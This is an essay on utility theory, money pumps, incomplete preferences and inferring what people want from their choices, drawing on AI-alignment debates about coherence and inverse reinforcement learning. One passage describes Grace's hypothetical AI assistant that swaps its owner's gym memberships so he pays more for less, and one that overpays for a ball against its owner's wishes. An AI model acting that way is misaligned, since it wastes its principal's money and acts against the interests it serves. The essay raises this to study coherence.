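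Thornley proposes a rule against choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. The donor turned down two readers and $100 when she made the first swap, so she refuses the second swap. The rule protects her from losing money, but she still can't rank readers against years of life, and no assignment of numbers to the schemes represents her preferences among them.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why not subagents* that such gaps tend to close. They treat a person with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function. Suppose one member of the donor's committee always puts reading first, the other always puts long life first, and either can veto a swap. The committee holds the plain reading scheme. It can swap this for the scheme for long life, and then swap that for the reading scheme with $100 left over. The first member vetoes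 the first swap, so the committee never gets the $100 that both members want. They would do better to agree in advance to make both swaps. Wentworth and Lorell expect such systems to make these agreements and so complete their preferences.

Thornley accepts that a committee with these vetoes can miss out, but replies that Wentworth and Lorell considered only one rule, under which each member considers only the next trade. A donor who looks further ahead, or who remembers what she has turned down, needn't lose anything.

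I find no general result here showing that a careful person with gaps in her preferences must fill them. Losing money doesn't prove that Ben's preferences are at fault, and the donor avoids losing any without having a utility function over the schemes. What the donor will accept today depends on what she refused yesterday, much as Eva's path round the lake depends on the path she took the day before. We therefore need at least some of the donor's history to describe her behaviour.

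### Flying to Paris and back

Once utility can depend on a person's whole history, it is hard to say what would count as losing. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts in 2021, describes a traveller who pays an airline to fly her to Paris and then pays it to fly her home. The traveller ends up where she began with less money, and the airline could claim to have used her as a money pump. She isn't worried, because she wanted to spend time in Paris and then come home.

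In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah challenged the use of arguments that treat losing money through a series of trades as a sign of inconsistency. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem works for any set of outcomes. If the outcomes are whole histories, Shah shows that every policy maximises some utility function, and a series of trades counts as a loss only if the person minds the history it produces. The theorem is more interesting if the outcomes are states of the world at one moment, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system cares only about such states, and he thinks they leave out some of what matters to us. The theorem also doesn't include the premise that people want to keep their money. In a later discussion, Shah pointed out that he might hand someone money without limit because he valued that person's happiness.

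In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo examined the disagreement and concluded that Shah was broadly right, although he thought the issue was more complex than Shah had made it seem. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions the essay relied on, but still stood by its main point.

Wentworth and Lorell made the opposite assumption in 2024, that an agent cares only about the state of the world at one final date. They proved that some policies can't then be optimal, whatever values the agent gives to the final states, unless it is indifferent between all of them. This assumption rules out too much human behaviour. The traveller ends up at home with less money, and Isabel ends up with a dollar less and a machine set to tea, so neither acted optimally for any such values.

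Assuming that more money is better, we can compare three kinds of utility function.

| What utility may depend on | Isabel's week of switching | Ben's two swaps |
|---|---|---|
| What the person has at the end | Never best | Never best |
| What the person consumes and pays, and when | Can be best | Never best |
| The whole history, including the trades | Can be best | Can be best |

The middle row separates Isabel from Ben, which is what most of us would want. But the distinction needs an argument, because a defender of Ben could insist that he enjoys trading.

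One way to check is to offer each of them the whole series as a single package. Isabel would happily pay a dollar on Monday for a week of coffee in the mornings and tea in the afternoons, and travellers buy return tickets all the time. Ben would refuse the package. Nobody could sell him, on day 0 or on day 10, the service of turning his 10 units into 12 and back again for 0.2. He accepts the parts and rejects the whole, which suggests that he doesn't want the swaps for their own sake. (His defender can say that he enjoys trades only when he makes them one at a time. That is possible, and one could ask him.)

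Grace makes a similar point against Shah. An observer may describe someone's behaviour as coherent, but whether it is coherent depends on what the person actually wants and believes. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are enjoying themselves, while the other are stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

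Her other example is an imaginary AI assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a dollar off in exchange for limiting him to evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the classes. The assistant might have wanted exactly this sequence, but more plausibly it wants its owner to have a good membership and keep his money, and weighs these aims differently in different comparisons. If it can notice the waste and change its behaviour, it has a reason to do so, whatever utility function an observer might fit to its purchases.

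On this view, coherence still matters even though any behaviour is coherent under some set of preferences. A person who notices that her preferences conflict will probably change them a little. Grace gives the example of a creature that sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue ones and sometimes as worth fifteen. The creature is much more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing the alternation between red and blue for its own sake. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this tendency is.

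She does allow for preferences that depend on the date. If a creature values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days, it has no internal conflict, so it has no obvious reason of its own to change. But other people may want it to change. If you would never pay $13 for a red ball and your assistant buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have done better together.

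Ben's case is harder to classify. On any one day, his preferences conflict no more than those of the creature that likes red balls on Tuesdays. But on both days he would rather have refused the first swap than made both, and he will realise this if he looks back on day 11. He therefore has a reason to change how he trades. He could refuse the first swap, commit himself in advance or learn to stick to a plan, all without changing how he feels about waiting.

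### Which preferences survive

In the second half of 2026, eight years after Shah's essay, a commenter reopened the argument beneath it. Others in the thread identify him as Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose claim that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent was Shah's target. He says Shah's objection misses how the argument works. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap, loses three cents a round. Training that grades an AI system on later results will penalise strategies that go in circles like this. The same happens to living things, and he thinks this is why most organisms act most of the time as if they had ranked their desires. One can imagine a creature that values the history with the circular trades above everything else, but he thinks training would remove such a preference.

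Another commenter, apparently Steven Byrnes, replied that this adds a premise. He said one must first give a reason why outcomes are what matter to the agent, and can then argue that a very capable agent of this kind will behave in certain ways. He accepts that training could supply the reason, and expects powerful AI systems to care almost entirely about outcomes, but he thinks the argument still needs that first step. Shah had made much the same point in 2018, when he wrote that we can't infer anything about an agent's goals from its intelligence without further facts about the world.

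Byrnes gives the example of a school class with a pretend stock market. Suppose none of the pupils cares about finishing with lots of pretend money, and they all just enjoy making the share prices show silly numbers. There will be easy profits everywhere and nobody will take them, but the pupils aren't failing at anything they care about. Another commenter in the thread replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, and that anyone who wanted a profit would then dominate the trading. They can both be right, because Byrnes is describing what the pupils want and the commenter is describing what happens to their share of the market.

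The exchange changes the question from whether a loss shows inconsistency to whether people who lose money this way survive. For organisms, an obvious candidate for the missing premise is natural selection. An animal that walks in circles uses up energy, and animals that waste less energy tend to leave more offspring. This is a biological reason to expect roughly stable rankings of food, shelter and safety, and it doesn't depend on any theorem about preferences.

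The less a pattern costs, the weaker this reason is. Natural selection can't remove people's susceptibility to money pumps if nobody operates them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found cycles in some participants' lottery choices, but those participants went home with their winnings because no one had led them round the cycle for a fee. To exploit Ben, a trader has to know when he will change his mind, be there on both dates, and face no competitors who would charge Ben less. Grace notes that people still choose inconsistently between Allais's gambles, so whatever pressure we have faced hasn't made us coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that there may also have been pressure towards incoherence, since hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal.

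Selection also gives us no reason to expect preferences that ignore time. It can remove wasteful behaviour, but preferences that change with hunger or the time of day often prevent waste. An animal that feeds at dawn, hides at noon and feeds again at dusk uses energy travelling between the same two places every day. It is doing what Isabel does with her drinks machine, and it will probably outlive one that saves energy by staying in the open all day.

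## Whether the function says what a person wants

Suppose the caterer now visits Anna every day and offers her an apple or a chocolate bar. After a year, her choices fill a list with 365 entries. Each entry takes one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer. If her choices have no pattern, we probably can't describe them in much less than 365 bits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible lists. Fewer than one in a thousand of the possible lists has a description that saves more than ten bits. A utility function that gives 1 to each day's choice and 0 to the other snack contains the same 365 bits, so it is no shorter than the list, and it has no entries for next year.

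Now suppose she takes chocolate on Fridays and fruit otherwise. With seven weekdays and two snacks, there are only 14 rules of this form, so four bits are enough to pick out hers once we have agreed on the form. Both functions make utility depend on the date, but only the second predicts choices we didn't use to build it, such as next year's.

### When a goal is the shorter description

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, has proposed that describing someone as pursuing a goal is useful only if it shortens the description of what they do. She defines a person as goal-directed to degree *g* if any rule of behaviour that served the goal equally well would take at least *g* more bits to describe than the person's utility function and beliefs together. The function built from Anna's patternless year fails this test, because writing it down takes as long as writing down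 her behaviour.

A utility function can shorten the description of a person's choices much more when the same options recur on many menus. Ten snacks make 1,013 menus of two or more, and listing what she would take from each requires about 2,290 bits. If her choices fit a ranking, 22 bits are enough to specify it. But the instruction "go down this list and take the first snack on the menu" is just as short and doesn't mention utility. To show that the goal helps describe her choices, we have to compare the description that uses it with the best one that doesn't.

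Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made such a comparison for a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle follows a table that gives its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. Described as an agent, it tries to reach one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional errors. The researchers began with even odds on the two descriptions and updated them by Bayes' rule, which raises the odds of the description that made the observed path more probable. We can convert their probabilities into bits, because a path with probability 1/2^*n* takes *n* bits to record.

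| Path | Listing the moves | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 50 bits | 26 bits | 54 bits |
| 66 steps to the blue balloon, by a detour | 132 bits | 121 bits | 104 bits |
| 100 random steps | 200 bits | 204 bits | 208 bits |

Each bit of difference in length between the two descriptions doubles the odds. The odds strongly favour the device for the circles and favour the agent for the detour, although the shortest route to the blue balloon would have taken only 36 steps. For the random path, the odds favour the device by about eleven to one, but this means little because both descriptions are longer than the plain list.

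A fourth path bears directly on people who change their minds. The triangle headed for the magenta balloon, but turned round before reaching it and went to the green one. Describing this path took 133 bits if the triangle was treated as an agent with a single fixed goal, and 93 if it was treated as a device. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent's goal change along the way, the description took only 44 bits. The probability of a change at step *t* is 1/(*t* + 1), so a change at step 19 adds about six bits, including two to specify the next balloon. One change of taste in a year therefore adds little to the description of a person's behaviour, but if she needs a new utility function every day, describing the changes takes more bits than listing what she did. Description length thus gives a precise way to distinguish a reasonable dated utility function from an empty one.

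Whether an agent is described more briefly by a goal or as a device depends on which devices the theorist allows. Orseau and colleagues point out that if we ignore computing time, describing the agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of bits more than describing it by its goal, enough for a program that works out how to reach the goal. This limit stays the same however long we watch the agent. They suggest counting computing time as well. This seems sensible, because the appeal of saying that a chess player wants to win is that we can then expect good moves without calculating them as she does.

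Orseau's comparison and its successors draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute beliefs and desires to anything if doing so helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea by scoring a goal on how much better it predicts behaviour than chance does. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it always goes to the cheese, the hypothesis that it wants cheese saves one bit per choice. If it goes there 80 per cent of the time, the hypothesis saves 0.28 bits, and if it moves at random, none. Multiplying the utilities by ten doesn't change the score. A goal that almost any route would achieve scores lower than a difficult one, because achieving it is weaker evidence of trying.

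The score is highest for any predictable behaviour if utility may depend on the behaviour itself. Over Anna's year with chocolate on Fridays, a function that always ranks fruit first, with some allowance for error, saves about 149 of the 365 bits. A function that includes the weekday saves all 365, but so does one that lists every date. MacDermott and colleagues suggest leaving a system's own actions out of the utility function or penalising complicated functions. Only the second helps here, because taking the snack is itself the action.

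A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the same score for wanting cheese as one that always finds it, because a perfect minimiser is as predictable as a perfect maximiser. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the minimiser's score a minus sign, but that would show only that the mouse avoids cheese, not whether it dislikes cheese or likes it and is bad at finding it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that no such score is an objective measure, since it shows only how well a model fits a system. Several models can make the same predictions, so even a perfect fit doesn't show which one is true.

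### Opposite wants behind the same choices

Computer scientists use *inverse reinforcement learning* to work out what someone wants from what they do, often so that a machine can act on the answer, for example by ordering Anna's snacks. They usually assume that people choose what they want, apart from random slips. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what we could learn without that assumption.

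They split a person into two parts. The reward function *R* measures how good each action is in each state. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. A pair of planner and reward function fits the person's policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*. Anna's policy is to order fruit for later days and take chocolate for the same afternoon, and at least five pairs fit it.

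| What she wants | How her planner works |
|---|---|
| To eat healthily | Gets her what she wants when she orders ahead, but fails when the tray is in front of her |
| To eat unhealthily | Gets her what she wants when the tray is in front of her, but fails when she orders ahead |
| Whatever she picks on each occasion | Always picks the best option |
| Anything but what she picks | Always picks the worst option |
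| Nothing, because all options are equal | Follows her policy whatever the rewards are |

The first pair is the account most people would give of Anna. The second pair reverses it, which isn't absurd, since people do order salad out of duty and later wish they had ordered the chips. The third pair combines the earlier 0–1 function with an explicit claim that she never makes a mistake.

More observation can't decide between these pairs, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state. They also prove that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. Therefore, whatever a machine does without knowing Anna's reward function, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss.

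### Why simplicity does not choose

The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Take the shortest pair that fits Anna. Applying its planner to its reward function gives her policy, and the instruction to do this is short.
2. From her policy, a few more lines produce any of the last three pairs in the table. For example, "give 1 to what the policy prescribes and 0 to everything else" defines the reward function of the third pair.
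3. Each of these pairs is therefore only slightly longer than the shortest pair. If the shortest takes 1,000 bits and the extra instructions take 50, none of them needs more than 1,050.

A similar argument covers the first two pairs. We can turn one into the other by putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner. A planner with a minus sign does what the original would do for the opposite rewards. Two minus signs take few bits, so we can hardly use simplicity to distinguish wanting to eat healthily from wanting to eat unhealthily. If each extra bit halved a pair's probability, the minus signs would make a pair noticeably less probable. But which pair needs them depends on the programming language, and observing behaviour could not correct wrong initial probabilities, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

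Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the story most people would tell is complicated, but they argue for this separately, and these results don't show it. A sensible account of someone's biases has to contain a lot of numbers. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include how large the effect is, and for whom. Judgements about what is irrational also vary between cultures, between people and within one person. The people Slovic and Tversky asked about Allais's gambles disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account that relies on such judgements needs information that isn't in the behaviour.

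Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Counting computing time seems to penalise the third pair, since its planner has to consult the policy once for every option. But a planner could detect a reward function built this way and run the policy inside it directly. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the last three pairs as they stand, but one could get around this by using the last pair in some states and the third in the others.

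### Can anything else choose?

One objection is that the same argument would apply to physics. Physicists also explain events by combining two things, laws and initial conditions. Someone could put everything that ever happens into the initial conditions, so that the laws explained nothing, and we don't give up on physics for that reason. So perhaps simplicity works better than the argument suggests, or fails everywhere. But in physics the choice of split makes no practical difference, because an engineer can use either of two versions that predict the same events. A machine that orders Anna's snacks, however, has to act differently depending on whether she wants to eat healthily or unhealthily, even though both accounts predict the same behaviour from her.

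Looking inside a person may help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She has a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat, and she calls, matching his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he will win, and want to flatter him with a big pot. In this hand the two aims are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether she called because her estimated chance of winning was high or because it was low. But we would still have to know that the variable named "chance of winning" really stood for that, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled.

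It is easier to ask a person what she wants, but her answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it we have to assume that people usually say what they want rather than the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. They infer that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being foolish. This seems right. We can still hope to find out what a person wants, but not from a utility function that only summarises her choices.

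Assuming a particular kind of planner helps, but it may not be enough to tell us what a person wants. Suppose we know that someone gives anything delayed a weight of 0.7, as Ben does, and we see her take a small treat now rather than a large one tomorrow. Either she likes the small treat more, or she likes the large one up to about 1.43 times (1/0.7) as much and is impatient. To tell which, we would need to see what she chooses when both treats are in the future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when people discount in this way, we usually can't learn enough about the reward function from their behaviour to determine which policy would be best by it.

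*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which experiments can identify a goal in principle. The observer must see everything and be free to design the situations. The agent must choose optimally and carry its goal over perfectly to new situations. The paper expresses doubt that agents built from language models meet these conditions. It isn't clear that Anna meets them either, because we were trying to find out whether she chooses optimally.

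An observer can also find mistakes where there are none. If the donor who couldn't compare teaching people to read with lengthening their lives is forced to choose, she might pick one scheme today and the other tomorrow. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that such forced choices look almost the same as those of someone who has a complete ranking but makes random errors. An observer who assumes that everyone has a complete ranking would then mistake her inability to compare the schemes for carelessness.

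### Mistakes and regret

If every act maximises utility, nobody is ever weak-willed or has good reason to regret anything except bad luck. Anna may still wish at bedtime that she had taken the apple, but she got what she wanted according to a utility function built from her choices.

A theory based on choices can still count some choices as mistakes. Suppose Anna takes the crisps without knowing that they contain nuts, to which she is allergic. We needn't conclude that she wanted an allergic reaction. The philosopher Johanna Thoma holds that even economists who identify preference with choice must describe the options in a way that fits what the person believes about them. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) calls this a restricted mentalism. On this view, Anna chose "harmless crisps" and was mistaken about the facts. This doesn't help with weakness of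 will, though, because her beliefs about the chocolate were all true.

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is better for someone like Anna without claiming to know what she really wants. They separate what she chooses from *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that may affect her choice but that someone choosing for her would not count as part of what she gets. Their examples include the date of the choice and the way the options are presented.

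Choices made at different times can support or contradict each other when the date of choice is left out of the object. Suppose the caterer has to decide whether to let people switch snacks on the day. If the objects are "an apple picked a week ahead" and "chocolate picked on the spot", neither of Anna's choices compares them. If the objects are just an apple and a chocolate bar, Anna chose the apple a week ahead and the chocolate on the day, so the caterer knows there is a conflict to settle.

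Bernheim and Rangel rank one object above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. Anna could have had crisps on both days but didn't choose them on either, so the apple and the chocolate both rank above the crisps. Neither the apple nor the chocolate ranks above the other, because she chose each once when she could have had the other.

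This ranking can't form a cycle if we know what she would take from every menu. If the apple ranked above the crisps, the crisps above the chocolate and the chocolate above the apple, she couldn't take any of them when offered all three, because each would have a higher-ranked one beside it. Even her cyclical answers on the caterer's form don't produce a cycle in this ranking. If she takes the apple from the full tray, the chocolate no longer ranks above it, which leaves the apple above the crisps and the crisps above the chocolate.

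We can also use the method to criticise Ben. His preference between 10 units on day 10 and 12 units on day 11 changes over time, so the method doesn't rank them. But on both days he would refuse the two swaps as a package, so the method ranks keeping his 10 units above swapping twice and losing 0.2 in fees.

An obvious objection is that the ranking leaves options unranked where advice would be most useful. Counting more conditions reveals more conflicts between choices, so fewer options can be ranked. Bernheim and Rangel allow theorists to leave out choices that they have independent grounds to distrust. The apple ranks first if we discount Anna's choice on 8 October because the sight of chocolate clouded her judgement, but the chocolate ranks first if we instead discount her order on 1 October because she couldn't imagine being hungry. Either step requires evidence about how she decided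 and a judgement about what makes a decision bad. Deciding what to treat as ancillary also takes judgement, much like Broome's limit on distinguishing outcomes. A defender can answer that the options should stay unranked because Anna's choices do conflict, and that anyone who claims her choices favour the apple has added a judgement of their own.

### Choices or states of mind

Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid appealing to states of mind as far as they can. Amartya Sen had argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that economists can't do so for long. If we define a person's preferences by her choices, he observed, she will appear to pursue her own interest whatever she does, as long as her choices are consistent. The claim that people pursue their own interest then becomes true by definition, when it could otherwise have been false.

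Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others. If the thought of someone being tortured makes you feel ill, you act out of *sympathy* when you help, and helping makes you better off. If the thought doesn't make you feel worse, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act out of *commitment*. You might then knowingly choose an option that leaves you worse off than another you could have chosen. One set of numbers can't represent both what a person chooses and what is good for her unless the two always agree. Sen suggested that people also rank their own preference rankings. Someone can wish he liked vegetarian food more, and Anna can wish she were a person who took the apple.

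The economist's best answer is the weaker claim that a utility function based on choices needn't describe welfare or motives, and may be more useful if it doesn't. Thoma points out that some of our choices are habits, some are impulses and some follow long deliberation. Researchers have also applied the same theory to rats and pigeons, which presumably decide differently from people. A theory that doesn't specify the mental causes of choices can cover all of these cases, provided the choices are consistent.

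Critics reply that it then explains nothing. If "Anna prefers chocolate" means that she chooses it whenever she can, her preference can't cause her to choose it. The economist Ian Little defended such explanations by comparing a set of preferences to a map of England. The map contains only what the terrain contains, yet it helps to explain the terrain. Likewise, knowing that Anna takes chocolate every Friday makes this Friday's choice less surprising. This is a weak explanation, and the 0–1 list doesn't provide even that, because it records only the choices she has already made.

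Philosophers who treat preferences as states of mind want more than a function that fits behaviour. Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a comparison of two options that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. For Franz Dietrich and Christian List, anything that plays the part of a desire in explaining choices counts as a desire. Both views are meant to let us explain actions as we do in everyday life, by what people want and believe.

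Thoma argues that treating preferences as mental states doesn't deliver this, for a reason that applies to the whole strategy of enlarging the state. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both were available on both days. Her flatmate can explain that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. To fit both choices with a utility function, he would have to describe the outcomes in much more detail, including the caffeine, the meeting, the quality of the tea and whether she was using up the last tea bag. The function would then represent her as preferring tea with all these features to coffee with all those features. He explained her choices without any such preference, citing only her liking for coffee and her wish to stay calm, which are attitudes to much simpler things.

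The more detail we add to the state to make a person's choices consistent, the less the resulting preferences resemble anything she would recognise as her reasons. On Thoma's view, a utility function helps explain what someone does by showing which features affect her choices, and we can infer her simpler attitudes from these features. It can do this even if she doesn't have a mental state for every detailed outcome.

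A philosopher on Hausman's side could answer that the flatmate's explanation is incomplete. It works only if nothing else outweighed the wish to stay calm, and an attitude that takes everything into account sounds like a detailed preference. Thoma replies that we can't tell from the detailed preference alone which considerations outweighed the others, and that weighing them may lead straight to a choice without creating a further mental state. She seems right about people who grab a drink on the way out. But someone who spends a month deciding between two jobs probably does judge that one is better, all things considered, and may go on thinking so even if she loses her nerve and takes the other. Weakness of will is possible only if judgement and choice can differ in this way, as they can in her case but not in the coffee drinker's.

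### Describing how people decide

In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Kaj Sotala responded to the failings of utility functions by recommending models of how people decide. His example was decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. He quoted Tim van Gelder's complaint that utility theory has no explanation of where utilities come from, treats them as fixed, and has no serious account of deliberation. Making utility depend on time lets utilities change, but it doesn't explain where they come from or how people deliberate.

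Decision field theory starts from expected utility and adds one feature at each of six further stages. The first lets the person's attention wander, so she gives more weight to some consequences at one moment and to others at the next. The second has her collect several such impressions and choose only when one option has enough support. The next three let her start out favouring one option, give early and late impressions different weights, and pay more attention to consequences as the moment of acting approaches. The last makes the process continuous in time.

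A simplified version shows what the first two additions do. Suppose Anna glances between the taste of the chocolate and the healthiness of the apple. Each glance at taste gives the chocolate a point, each glance at health gives the apple one, and she chooses when one snack leads by a fixed number of points. If 60 per cent of her glances go to taste and a lead of one is enough, she takes the chocolate 60 per cent of the time, after a single glance. If she waits for a lead of three, she takes it 77 per cent of the time, after about eight glances on average. The model also predicts how long she will take to decide, which a utility function alone does not. With a required lead of three, she needs nine glances on average if she divides them equally, but fewer than four if 90 per cent of them go to taste. This agrees with the finding that people decide slowly when they are close to indifferent.

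The stage that adds distance from the act ought to explain Anna's change of mind, but it can also predict the opposite change. As Sotala describes it, the push of punishments fades faster with distance than the pull of rewards. That fits people who sign up for a parachute jump and refuse at the door. But if guilt is the punishment for eating chocolate, Anna should order the chocolate and then switch to the apple, the opposite of what she did. We could make the theory fit by counting the loss of the chocolate as a punishment attached to the apple, but that relies on the same freedom in describing outcomes that made the utility function hard to refute.

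Readers of Sotala's essay raised a more practical objection, that a model is useful only if it predicts better than its rivals. One pointed out that simple economic models predict that people buy less of a good when its price rises and that rent limits lead to shortages, whereas the evidence for decision field theory came from rather artificial laboratory tests. Sotala agreed that utility functions are sometimes a useful model of people and said he should have written so in the essay. Another reader called the prediction about prices trivial. Which model is better depends on the question. A psychologist needs Anna's glances to explain why she hesitated, but an economist doesn't need them to predict how much chocolate an office will eat after a price rise.

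Expected utility is also the special case of decision field theory where attention never shifts, so the larger theory can't fit the data worse. It compresses the data better only if its extra features save more bits than it takes to describe them. The theory still needs a value for each snack. Sotala noted that the 1993 version keeps those values fixed over time, although we know they change. A theorist who wants the chocolate to lose its appeal after lunch has to put hunger into the state here too.

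*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) does away with these values. It suggests that people choose by completing patterns they have learned from those around them, and that maximising utility is one such pattern. It argues that this is simpler than theories of rational choice, which need both a mechanism that maximises and a utility function for every context. That criticism is fair when someone writes a new function for each occasion, but less so for a short rule like Anna's Fridays. The new theory also needs detail about each person. To predict that Anna will swap her apple for chocolate while the colleague at the next desk keeps his, it has to specify what each of them has learned, which could take as many bits as specifying their tastes.
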